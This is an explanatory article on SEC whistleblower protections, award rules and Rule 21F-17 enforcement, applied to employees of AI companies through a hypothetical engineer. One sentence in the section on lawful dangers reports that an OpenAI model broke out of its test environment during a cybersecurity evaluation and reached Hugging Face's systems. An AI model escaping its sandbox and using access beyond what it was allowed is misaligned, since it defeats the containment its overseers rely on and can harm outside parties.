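# SEC whistleblower protections and nondisclosure agreements at AI companies

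## What protections does the SEC offer whistleblowers, and why do they apply to AI companies?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces securities law, the federal rules on selling shares and similar investments, and runs a whistleblower programme. Someone who reports a possible violation to the SEC may receive a share of the resulting penalties and may sue an employer who punishes them for reporting. Nobody may use a contract or a threat to stop that person from contacting the SEC. Congress and the SEC created these protections between 2002 and 2011, after two financial disasters, without artificial intelligence in mind. The protections apply to AI companies because those companies sell shares to investors and pay their staff partly in shares.

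### What the SEC polices

In the 1920s, American companies often sold stock by promising enormous profits while telling buyers almost nothing about the business. After the crash of 1929, Congress passed the first federal securities laws and created the SEC to administer them. Those laws are based on disclosure, the principle that anyone who asks investors for money owes them honest information. The SEC's stated mission is to protect investors, keep markets fair and orderly, and help businesses raise capital. That mission doesn't include product safety, so the SEC takes an interest in a dangerous drug or AI model when someone has misled investors about it.

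A security is a share, an option or a similar investment interest, whether or not it trades on an exchange. Startups issue several kinds, which the SEC describes in a short guide for founders. A stock option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy shares later at a price set when the option is granted. A restricted stock unit is a promise of shares once the holder has met certain conditions. Both usually vest, meaning the employee earns them in stages, most often by staying in the job. Vested equity is the part already earned, and at a fast-growing AI company it can be worth far more than the employee's salary.

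Before selling shares to the general public in an initial public offering (IPO), a company must file a registration statement, a long disclosure document, and wait for the SEC to declare it effective. After the IPO, the company must publish regular reports, as the SEC explains in its guide to raising capital. Its shares normally trade on an exchange, which makes it a listed company. A private company avoids these requirements by using exemptions from registration, for instance by selling shares only to wealthy investors it already knows.

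### Why an unlisted AI company is still within reach

Securities that are exempt from registration are still subject to antifraud law. The SEC's general antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids anyone to make an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, or to leave out a material fact when the omission makes their other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

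The law professor Elizabeth Pollman stresses in *Private Company Lies* (2020) that this rule covers the stock of both private and public companies, although nearly all the court decisions concern public ones. Her leading example is Theranos, a blood-testing startup that never listed its shares. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, raised more than $700 million. According to the SEC, Holmes told investors to expect over $100 million of revenue in 2014, but Theranos took in barely $100,000 that year. Holmes settled the SEC's fraud charges in 2018 while maintaining she had done nothing wrong. The story had come out because employees talked to the *Wall Street Journal*.

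Employees who hold their company's securities are investors, so they can be victims of securities fraud too. The SEC adopted Rule 701 in 1988 so that private companies could sell securities to their employees without a registration statement (SEC, 1999). The rule's preliminary notes warn companies that these sales remain subject to the antifraud provisions (*§ 230.701 Exemption for offers and sales of securities*, in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations). A company that sells employees more than $10 million of securities under the rule within twelve months, including option grants, must also give them financial statements and information about the investment's risks. A private AI company that pays researchers in large blocks of equity will pass that threshold quickly, and must then disclose to its employees some of what a listed company must disclose to the public.

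In December 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a private company, and its former chief executive for allegedly defrauding shareholders whose stock the company bought back. Many of those shareholders were employees in a stock plan who could turn their shares into cash only by selling them to the company. In *SEC Reaffirms the Broad Reach of Rule 10b-5 to Private Companies*, the law firm WilmerHale described the case as a reminder that the antifraud rules govern every securities transaction. However, according to a commentary on the case at JD Supra, a legal publishing site, the SEC rarely takes an interest in private company transactions.

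The leading AI developers now include both public and private companies. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reported as a record IPO. OpenAI is still private. It filed confidential IPO paperwork with the SEC in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, but told O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Its finance chief has since told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*.

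Insiders matter more to the SEC while a company stays private. Winship argues in *Private Company Fraud* that the decline in the number of public companies does hidden harm by depriving regulators of information they need to detect and punish fraud. Analysts and short sellers scrutinize the accounts that a listed company publishes. A private company is also subject to the antifraud rules but doesn't produce the same flow of public documents, so a false statement to investors may be visible only to the people who work there. WeWork, the office-rental startup, is an example of how a private company may respond to a leak. Pollman recounts that, years before WeWork's failed IPO, a former employee gave reporters an internal document showing that the company was well short of its financial goals. WeWork reported the leak to federal prosecutors and sued the former employee.

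### The contracts an engineer signs

Ruth, a hypothetical engineer, resigns after three years at a private AI company. The company granted her options on 40,000 shares, vesting evenly over four years, so 30,000 have vested. During her last year, the company told investors in a funding round that its newest model had passed an outside security test. Ruth worked on the test and knows the model failed.

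Ruth has been under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) since her first week. An NDA is a contract that forbids sharing specified information, in her case anything confidential about the company's models, tests and customers. On her last day, the company offers her a departure agreement, a contract that a worker signs on leaving a job. In exchange for two months' pay, she would release the company from any legal claims and accept a non-disparagement clause, which forbids her to criticise the company even with public or true information. She could then no longer tell a newspaper that she thinks the company is careless, which the NDA alone allows as long as she reveals nothing confidential.

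Near the end, the agreement also includes an award waiver, by which Ruth gives up any government payment for whistleblowing, and a term that lets the company cancel her 30,000 vested options if she refuses to sign. It lacks a carve-out, a sentence that would exempt reports to the government from its restrictions.

The equity term is the most realistic part of the example. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

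### Payment, protection from retaliation, and the ban on impeding reports

People often speak of "SEC whistleblower protection" as one thing. It is three, and Ruth could have any one of them without the others.

First, the SEC must pay people whose original information leads to a successful enforcement case with monetary sanctions above $1 million. The payment is between 10% and 30% of what the government collects. *Section 922 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2010) created this requirement by adding Section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act.

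The same section prohibits retaliation. It forbids employers to fire, demote, suspend, threaten or harass a worker for reporting to the SEC, and lets the worker sue for reinstatement and double back pay. An older provision, Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, protects whistleblowers at listed companies, including workers who report only internally.

SEC Rule 21F-17 bans agreements that impede reports. Under the rule, "no person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

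Each protection has its own conditions, and the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) sets out several of them. Suppose Ruth signs the departure agreement, keeps quiet, and nobody punishes her. She can't claim an award or bring a retaliation case. Her employer may still have broken Rule 21F-17 by presenting the contract, because an attempt to impede reporting can violate the rule even if it fails. Only the SEC can bring that case.

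Suppose that Ruth, before resigning, complains to her manager about the false claim to investors, and the manager fires her that afternoon. Section 21F gives her no retaliation claim, because she had not yet written to the SEC. Section 806 would ordinarily not help either, because her employer is unlisted. She can still send the SEC what she knows and might receive an award. If she had written to the SEC a week earlier, she could sue over the dismissal even if the agency never opened an investigation.

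A company's private status matters less for the other two mechanisms. Under Section 21F, the SEC pays for information about violations by any company, and it has enforced Rule 21F-17 against a private company, Monolith Resources, over its employee separation agreements. The rule also applies outside employment, and the SEC has used it against firms that tried to silence their investors and customers.

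### From Enron to the 2011 rules

Congress passed each of these laws after a financial collapse. Enron, an energy-trading company, failed in 2001 after years of accounting fraud that only employees had seen. Congress responded the next year with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 806 of that act let employees of listed companies challenge a dismissal for reporting fraud, but it gave them no incentive to risk their jobs by coming forward.

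After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a programme to pay whistleblowers through the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed on 21 July 2010. The SEC (2011) published its final rules for the programme the following June. Congress wrote the awards, the retaliation ban and the SEC's duty to protect whistleblowers' identities into the statute. It also provided that no agreement can waive an employee's rights under Section 806. But Section 922 contains no general ban on contracts that keep people from talking to the SEC. The agency added that ban itself in Rule 21F-17, one of the 2011 rules, under a broad power to issue rules that carry out the section. A future Commission could therefore narrow the ban through rulemaking, while cutting the awards below 10% would take an act of Congress.

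Sayidali and colleagues, who want a whistleblower law written for AI, argue from this history that financial whistleblower laws have always come only after a disaster, and that lawmakers need not repeat that with AI. They are advocates, but the dates of the laws support their claim about timing.

### Dangers that break no law

Section 21F defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information "relating to a violation of the securities laws". Ruth fits the definition because her employer misled investors. If the company had instead released the model and said nothing to investors about the failed test, she might have no securities violation to report, even if she was right that criminals would use the model to break into hospitals.

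The central difficulty in using securities law to protect AI insiders is that the risks they want to report may not involve lawbreaking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert study requested by California's governor, observes that most existing whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking. An AI company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may well have created a risk without breaking any law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same complaint in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Sayidali and colleagues describe a more recent case, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether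 any current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

Employees who report conduct they reasonably believe broke securities law are protected from retaliation, without having to prove a violation. Even a danger that is lawful in itself can become a securities matter if a company makes misleading statements about it to people buying its shares, including its own employees.

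Insiders can also report a contract that impedes reports to the SEC. Such a contract violates Rule 21F-17 whether or not the signer has a danger or anything else to report. Whistleblowers did this in 2024, when they complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff.

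## How do SEC whistleblower awards work, and do they bring out information?

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in a case. The awards come from a fund financed by violators' payments. Most tips do not lead to an award. In fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September, the agency received about 27,000 tips and granted awards to 48 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

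### From the tip to the payment

If Ruth, the engineer whose company misled investors about a failed security test, decides to tell the SEC, she fills in Form TCR ("tip, complaint or referral") and declares under penalty of perjury that what she has written is true as far as she knows. If she first gives the agency her information in some other way, she then has thirty days to submit the form. Judge Rogers (2026) sets out this deadline and several of the other conditions in *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, an opinion for the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

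Ruth can file anonymously, but only through a lawyer. The lawyer checks her identity, keeps her signed form and submits the tip without her name. She must identify herself to the SEC before it will pay her. Anonymity may protect her less than she hopes. If only four people worked on the security test, her managers can guess who sent the tip.

Her tip must also be voluntary. Under the SEC's rules, this means she must submit it before the SEC, Congress, another federal authority, a state attorney general or certain other regulators ask her about the same subject in an investigation. An informal email from investigators counts as much as a subpoena. If a Senate committee investigating AI security wrote to Ruth on Monday and she filed her form on Tuesday, she would ordinarily be ineligible for an award. A letter sent only to her employer would not disqualify her, because the rule covers requests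 to the whistleblower or her representative.

The information must be original, meaning it must come from Ruth's own knowledge or analysis and be new to the SEC. Her knowledge comes from watching the model fail. An outsider can qualify through analysis, for instance by comparing a company's claims to investors with technical results the agency hadn't checked. Repeating a newspaper story doesn't qualify unless the person claiming the award was a source for it.

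Original information earns an award only if it prompts SEC staff to open an investigation or contributes significantly to one already under way. In an order that became final in December 2025, the SEC (2025) rejected a claim because none of the claimant's information had helped its investigations. Staff did not recall communicating with the claimant, who had also applied too late.

Applying for an award is a separate step from submitting a tip, and it may come years later. When an enforcement case ends with sanctions above the $1 million threshold, the SEC posts a notice of covered action on its website. Ruth then has ninety days to apply for her share. Claims staff review the application and issue a preliminary determination, which recommends an award or a denial. Ruth can contest it before the Commission makes a final order. In fiscal 2025, the programme's preliminary determinations recommended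 82 awards and 114 denials, and it handled another 198 matters through a shorter summary procedure.

A claimant who is denied an award can appeal to a federal appeals court, but one who receives an award within the 10% to 30% range can't appeal its size. Desiree Fixler, a former head of sustainability at the German asset manager DWS, accused the firm of exaggerating its environmental credentials. The SEC denied her award claim on 9 April 2026, and in her *Petition for Review* (2026) she asked the D.C. Circuit to review that order. Her accusation is close to Ruth's, since both women say that a company misrepresented its conduct to investors, and neither claim depends on the company having falsified its accounts.

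### Lawyers, compliance staff and safety testers

Some insiders face tighter rules because their jobs give them access to confidential information or make them responsible for stopping misconduct internally. A company lawyer generally can't claim an award for information from confidential communications with the client unless the rules of professional conduct permit the disclosure, for example to prevent serious financial harm to investors. Law360's *D.C. Circuit* (2024) describes an in-house lawyer whose tip led to enforcement action against his company and some of its executives. The court upheld the SEC's refusal to pay him, holding that he had not submitted the tip to serve his client's interests.

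The rules also restrict compliance officers, internal auditors, outside accountants, and directors or executives who learn of misconduct because someone reports it to them. They can usually claim an award only if they have reason to think a report will prevent substantial injury to the company or its investors, if the company is obstructing an investigation, or if 120 days have passed since they raised the matter with the right people internally. SEC employees, law enforcement officers, and anyone with a criminal conviction connected to the case can't claim at all.

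AI companies employ many people whose work looks a little like compliance. The restriction applies to employees whose principal duties are compliance or internal audit, so it probably doesn't cover Ruth, who tests models. It is less clear whether it covers someone who checks each release against the company's safety policy or a state AI law, and that person may be the most likely to notice a false statement to investors. The cautious course would be to report internally and wait the 120 days, but an investigator might call during that time, and the tip would then no longer be voluntary.

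### What a $40 million case pays

Suppose the SEC wins its case against Ruth's employer and a court orders the company to pay $40 million, but the company runs out of cash after paying $25 million. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*, the threshold for an award depends on the sanctions ordered, while the award itself depends on the money collected. Ruth's award would therefore be between $2.5 million and $7.5 million, rather than the $4 million to $12 million it would be if the company paid in full. The award waiver in her departure agreement would take this money from her.

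| Sanctions ordered | Money collected | Award at 10% | Award at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $25 million | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| $40 million | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| $1.1 million | $1.1 million | $110,000 | $330,000 |
| $900,000 | $900,000 | no award | no award |

The row with nothing collected is realistic. In September 2025 the SEC granted an award to someone who had explained complicated transactions to its staff and identified key witnesses, but it paid nothing because it had collected nothing. The 10% to 30% range applies to the combined award for all whistleblowers in a case. If a colleague of Ruth's submitted equally useful evidence and the SEC set the total at 20%, the two would share $5 million.

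In the $900,000 case, Ruth gets nothing, even if her evidence was decisive and the company pays in full, because there is no covered action. But the SEC adds up the sanctions from different orders in the same action, which can bring a case over the $1 million threshold. Sanctions are especially likely to fall short when an insider reports only an unlawful contract. The SEC's penalty against Monolith Resources over its separation agreements, for example, was $225,000.

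Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should receive the full 30% if it expects that share to come to no more than $5 million, which means expected collections below about $16.7 million. The presumption can fail if the whistleblower gave little help, delayed without good reason or took part in the misconduct. Ruth's case is too large for the presumption, so she could receive less than someone with a smaller case. If the SEC settled on 15% of $25 million, she would get $3.75 million, while a whistleblower whose case brings in $16 million can expect $4.8 million.

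Where the presumption doesn't apply, the SEC pays more for significant information, for continuing help to its staff, and for tips about ongoing harm or harm it would struggle to detect alone. It can also pay more to someone who used the company's internal reporting system. It pays less if the whistleblower was culpable, interfered with that system or delayed unreasonably in reporting. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay, four for culpability and none for interference.

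People whose pay vests over time are especially at risk of reporting late. Ruth left with a quarter of her options unvested. If she had stayed another year to earn them before reporting, the SEC might have reduced her award. The whistleblower law firm Constantine Cannon describes two claimants who received less than the maximum 30% because they had waited 20 and 23 months.

The SEC's whistleblower programme gives nothing to an employee who reports a problem only inside her company. If she brings the same information to the SEC within 120 days, she gets credit from the date of her internal report. In *Jane Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled against a woman who had complained internally but had not taken her information directly to the SEC. She had asked the agency to exempt her from the 120-day rule, and the court found that it could reasonably refuse,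 according to Bloomberg Government's *Whistleblower Who Reported Internally Loses Bid for SEC Award* (2026).

### Awards and enforcement since 2023

| Fiscal year | People granted awards | Total awards | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | about $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | over $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | over $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | over $158 million | $2.4 million |

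These totals vary widely because a few awards make up much of them. A single award of almost $279 million accounted for nearly half of the 2023 total listed in Jonsson's *SEC Whistleblower Program Sees Dramatic Drop in 2025 Award Payouts*. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) recorded the programme's third-highest annual total, but two people shared about $98 million of it, according to the whistleblower law firm Phillips & Cohen.

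The number of people paid hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but the total amount paid fell by three quarters. Denials are a better guide to how the SEC treated claimants in 2025. It denied awards to 275 people that fiscal year, so about 15% of those who received a final decision succeeded. Sadoudi (2026), in *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, calculates a similar rate of 15.6%, down from 34.53% in 2024. A drop that large is hard to explain by the absence of one or two very large awards, though a batch of weak claims could explain some of it.

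The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower award claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By the end of the year, however, it had more than doubled the previous year's award total. It made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to its 16 November annual report, as cited in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). Smoak, whose firm represents whistleblowers, still thinks the agency has become stingier.

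Two large awards explain much of the recovery and make up over two fifths of the year's total. In April 2026 one whistleblower received more than $50 million for information about a company that had misled investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). In June, WFTV's *Whistleblower's tip leads to $20M SEC award in Florida case* (2026) reported another award, of nearly $20 million.

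The number of tips has risen, but two people account for a large share of them. In *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*, the law firm Carlton Fields reports that these two sent about 7,000 tips in 2023 and about 14,000 in 2024, while everyone else sent about 11,000 each year. In 2025, the same two sent roughly 12,000 of the 27,000 tips, and everyone else sent about 15,000. Tips from everyone else therefore rose by more than a third in the year when awards collapsed. That doesn't show that money is unimportant to tipsters, because most of them could not have known that awards would collapse.

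Awards also lag behind enforcement. The money granted in 2026 came from cases the SEC had already won, often after years of investigation, so the rise is a poor guide to what a tip sent today will earn. The agency's current caseload is a better guide, and it is shrinking. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), compared with 784 in fiscal 2023. The 2026 count was 22% below the previous year's, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*, and covers the first full fiscal year under SEC Chairman Paul Atkins.

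The SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, including $343 million in civil penalties and $752 million in illegal profits with interest (EconoTimes, *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief*, 2026). Even if whistleblowers had prompted every case and the government collected every dollar, awards at the maximum 30% would total about $330 million, a little over half of what the SEC granted in 2023. Whistleblowers can also earn a share of what other agencies collect in related cases, so total awards could be higher.

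The SEC's leaders say they don't measure success by case counts or dollar totals. WilmerHale interprets their recent statements as encouraging staff to open more cases that fit the leaders' priorities. A sound tip about one of those priorities may still succeed, but an AI insider can't assume that false statements about model safety are among them.

### Telling a journalist first

In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the SEC's denial of an award to a man who had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme. He was not entitled to an award because he gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way, Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* reports.

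The court had explained its reasoning on late tips more fully in April, in the separate case of John Doe, a pseudonym. Doe told the news media about misconduct at a large company. SEC staff read the coverage, opened an investigation and eventually won a case with sanctions above $1 million. A congressional committee contacted Doe within days of the disclosure, the SEC did so in the following months, and he cooperated with both. But he filed Form TCR more than eleven months after the SEC first contacted him, and the agency denied him an award because his tip was not voluntary.

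Doe pointed out that, under the law, information that has appeared in the press still counts as original if the claimant was a source for the story. He argued that a disclosure to the press should therefore also count as a voluntary one to the SEC. Rogers rejected this argument because originality concerns where information comes from, while voluntariness concerns how it reaches the government. Doe could have spoken to reporters and still qualified if he had also told the SEC, or another authority on its list, before any such authority contacted him. The court rejected his free-speech argument because he lost the award for failing to tell the government in time, not for talking to the press.

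Doe also argued, more simply, that a person acts "voluntarily" when he acts of his own free will, whether or not somebody asked him to. The judges didn't decide this argument because he hadn't raised it with the SEC first. Another claimant who does so might do better, particularly since the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

He did win on one point. The SEC can waive its requirements for a whistleblower when that serves the public interest, and it had waived the voluntariness condition before, but it dismissed Doe's request for a waiver in a footnote. The court found this explanation inadequate and ordered the agency to reconsider, so Doe may still receive an award. Two other whistleblowers in the matter got $12 million, according to Courthouse News' *DC Circuit probes whistleblower bid for SEC award* (2025). The full D.C. Circuit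 declined to rehear the case in June. The docket for the Supreme Court's *John Doe, Applicant v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) shows that Doe then got an extension, until 20 November, to ask the justices for review.

A related dispute went to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The whistleblowers had published reports of the misconduct and also sent the SEC tip forms. The SEC refused to pay them because its staff had found the published reports on their own, so the forms had not caused the investigation. In *The Importance of NWC's Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC*, the National Whistleblower Center (2026), an advocacy group, calls this a technicality that will deter people from going to the press. The group argued in its brief that Congress meant to protect disclosures to the news media. Sherron Watkins, who warned Enron's chairman about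 its accounts, and Erika Cheung, who exposed problems at Theranos, joined the brief.

The advocates have a fair point about the programme's purpose, because in both disputes the SEC acted on information that the whistleblowers had made public and then refused to pay them. The SEC answers that it wants information early and directly, and that a newspaper has no arrangement to pass on what a source knows. Someone in Ruth's position can avoid the voluntariness problem by filing the form before she speaks to a reporter, or on the same day. An engineer who signs an open letter without filing may lose the award if an investigator reads the letter and calls first.

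### Whether payment brings insiders forward

Researchers can study only frauds that have been exposed, so it is hard to tell how many more would surface if the rewards were larger. The best-known study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, before the SEC's present programme existed. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

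To test whether money motivates employees to expose fraud, the three economists compared health care with other industries. Health care fraud often involves false bills to the government, so employees can use the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. This gap is consistent with rewards working, but health care also differs in other ways. Many ordinary employees handle the paperwork for false bills, and that alone could make them more likely to expose the fraud.

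A reward has to compensate for damage to the employee's career. In the same study, 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) came closer to an experiment in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* by using appeals court rulings that changed the financial incentives under the False Claims Act in only some parts of the country. Where the incentives became stronger, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, the Justice Department joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlement. If money had mainly attracted people with worthless claims, those shares should have fallen.

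In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies already exposed to state laws that reward whistleblowers with companies for which the new SEC programme was a bigger change. They estimate that the programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud in the second group by 12% to 22% relative to the first. Nobody can count undetected fraud directly, so the estimate depends on how well they inferred it from other evidence. Award statistics miss this deterrent effect because prevented fraud produces no tips.

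Whistleblowers also seem to make cases stronger. Andrew Call, Gerald Martin, Nathan Sharp and Jaron Wilde (2018) studied enforcement actions over false financial statements and found that actions involving a whistleblower began sooner and ended in higher penalties and longer prison sentences. Selection may explain some of this, because employees are more likely to report serious frauds and investigators are more likely to pursue them hard.

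After looking at the American system, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority told Parliament in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014) that they had found no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of disclosures. They also objected that rewards help only the few whose information leads to a successful case. The later studies by Dey and colleagues and by Berger and Lee weaken the first claim considerably, but the second is still true, as the SEC's figures for 2025 show.

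Together, the studies make it likely that rewards bring out more evidence of financial fraud. They give weaker support for expecting rewards to get AI researchers to come forward, because they concern false accounts and false bills, where investigators can often put a dollar figure on the wrongdoing. A misleading claim about a security test may be just as dishonest but lead to much smaller sanctions, and the size of the award depends on the sanctions, not on the danger to the public.

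AI researchers may also have more to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's departure agreement. An award would replace that sum only if the SEC collected about $6.7 million and paid out 30%, or collected $20 million and paid out 10%. Most tips don't lead to an award. In 2025 the SEC received about 300 tips for every person it granted an award, not counting tips from the two prolific tipsters. The comparison is rough, because the awards relate to tips from earlier years and many tips are hopeless. A well-documented report from someone like Ruth would have a much better chance than the average tip, but she would still be foolish to give up vested equity in expectation of an award.

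### The lawyers in the middle

Most people with a serious tip will want a lawyer, and those who want anonymity must have one. Whistleblower lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so they choose clients whose cases look likely to pay. The law professor Alexander Platt argues in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023) that the SEC has in effect left much of the work of sorting good tips from bad to these lawyers. Platt found, using records he obtained through freedom of information requests, that a small group of lawyers who regularly handle these cases, some of them former SEC officials, represented a disproportionate share of successful claimants. He objects that these lawyers earn large fees for performing a public function with little public accountability.

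The pattern may be harmless. An experienced lawyer attracts strong cases, turns away weak ones and knows how to present evidence, so that lawyer's clients would win more often even if SEC staff didn't know who represented them. The agency also needs help sorting tips when two people can send it 12,000 in a year. These points address the suspicion of favouritism better than they address Platt's complaint about accountability. Outsiders can't easily test either explanation, because the SEC removes names and many other details from its award orders to protect whistleblowers.

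The same few firms are prominent in public debate about the programme. Stephen Kohn, a partner at the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, argued John Doe's case in the D.C. Circuit and is also counsel on the National Whistleblower Center's brief in the Eleventh Circuit. Jonsson, who wrote about the drop in awards in 2025, was an intern at his firm. Their figures match the SEC's where the two overlap, but they have an interest in larger and more frequent awards.

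Lawyers' choice of cases may matter more to AI insiders than favouritism. A lawyer working for a share of the award has good reason to represent someone who can show that a company invented $50 million of revenue. The same lawyer may turn Ruth away if the likely penalty for the false security claim is close to $1 million, or if it's unclear whether the SEC would bring the case. She could still file in her own name without a lawyer, but to file anonymously she would need to find one willing to work for a fee or for free.

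## What does Rule 21F-17 forbid, and how has the SEC enforced it?

The SEC first enforced Rule 21F-17, which bans impeding reports to the agency, in April 2015. By January 2025 it had listed 34 enforcement actions under the rule, 12 of them from 2024. Most of the actions concern language that employers presented to their staff, as Regulatory & Compliance's *Words Matter* (2023) observed when there were nearly two dozen. Ruth's departure agreement, which has an award waiver and no carve-out, would be typical of these cases.

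### The wording of the rule

The main provision, which the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* gives in full, begins with "no person", so it binds more than employers. The SEC used it against Leon Vaccarelli, a broker who agreed to return a customer's money only if she promised not to discuss the matter with the SEC or with FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. An AI startup that bought out an unhappy early investor on the same condition would also risk SEC enforcement.

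The rule's phrase "any action to impede" covers much more than contracts. SEC staff warn that codes of conduct, compliance manuals and training materials can break the rule. Behaviour can too, and in a 2016 case the SEC charged a company president who had threatened, during an investigation, to fire employees who spoke to the agency.

The rule protects people who are "communicating directly" with SEC staff, so Ruth must be able to reach the agency without going through her manager or the company's lawyers. Professional rules normally stop a lawyer from contacting someone on the other side without the consent of that side's lawyer, but a second paragraph of Rule 21F-17 lets SEC staff talk to Ruth without asking her employer's counsel if she approaches the SEC first. The rule covers only communication with the SEC. A clause that kept Ruth from speaking to a newspaper or an AI safety charity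 would not break the rule as long as she remained free to go to the SEC.

The communication must be about a "possible securities law violation", so Ruth doesn't have to be right that her employer broke the law. The contract doesn't have to mention securities either, because a ban on discussing anything confidential with anyone also covers reports to the SEC.

The rule has one exception, for confidentiality agreements about information that comes from the legal representation of a client. If the company's lawyers wrote Ruth a confidential memo on whether the company had to tell investors about the failed security test, it could usually hold her to an agreement not to disclose that advice. The test results themselves are not legal advice, and copying a lawyer into the email would not normally make them legal advice.

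### Why the SEC need not find a silenced whistleblower

A failed attempt to impede reporting can still break the rule, so the SEC doesn't have to show that a company enforced a clause or that anyone kept quiet because of it. In its first case under the rule, the agency penalized a company even though it wrote that it knew of no employee whom the company had prevented from speaking. *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, makes the same observation about later cases.

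There is also a practical reason for letting the SEC bring a case without identifying anyone the clause silenced. Someone whose contract scares her into silence will not tell the SEC about it, so if the agency had to find such a person, it would lose the cases in which the clause was most effective at preventing reports.

The SEC has penalized companies for template clauses that might deter employees from reporting, even when nobody had invoked them. Companies can fairly complain about this, but an employee may obey a clause simply because she signed it, without any threat from the company. The SEC's cases are weak evidence of how often these clauses deterred employees, because the orders can't show how many reports the agency lost.

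### Clauses that break the rule

The plainest violation is a requirement to get the company's consent. When KBR, an engineering company in Houston, investigated complaints of misconduct, including possible securities violations, its investigators had the employees they interviewed sign a confidentiality form. The form forbade them to discuss the interview without the law department's permission and warned that they could lose their jobs if they did. KBR used the form before the rule existed and kept using it after the rule took effect. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), the company settled for $130,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

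Requiring employees to notify the company can deter whistleblowers nearly as much as requiring them to ask permission. BlueLinx, a distributor of building products in Atlanta, told departing employees to inform its legal department before they disclosed confidential business information to outsiders, and made no exception for the SEC. Griffith and Jones, in *SEC Issues Cease-and-Desist Order Against Severance Agreement Clause Limiting Whistleblowers' Rights*, quote the SEC's view that employees had to choose between identifying themselves as whistleblowers and risking their severance pay. For someone like Ruth, a notice clause also removes the benefit of filing anonymously.

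In 2015, shortly after the KBR case, the security and cash-transport company Brink's added a clause to its confidentiality agreement requiring employees who broke the agreement to pay $75,000. Thousands of new employees signed it each year, according to the SEC. In January 2017, Brink's began giving executives a severance agreement that explained whistleblower protections, but it kept the restrictive language for rank-and-file staff until April 2019. It paid a $400,000 penalty in 2022, according to NYU's database of SEC enforcement actions.

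An award waiver leaves employees free to report to the SEC but makes them give up any whistleblower award. BlueLinx also added one of these to all its severance agreements in mid-2013, nearly two years after the rule took effect, and about 160 people signed, according to JD Supra. The company paid $265,000 over its two faulty clauses. The SEC brought similar cases against Health Net, a health insurer, six days later and against BlackRock, the asset manager, in January 2017. The SEC reasons that Congress chose to encourage insiders to report by offering them money, so a company that takes the money away obstructs the programme.

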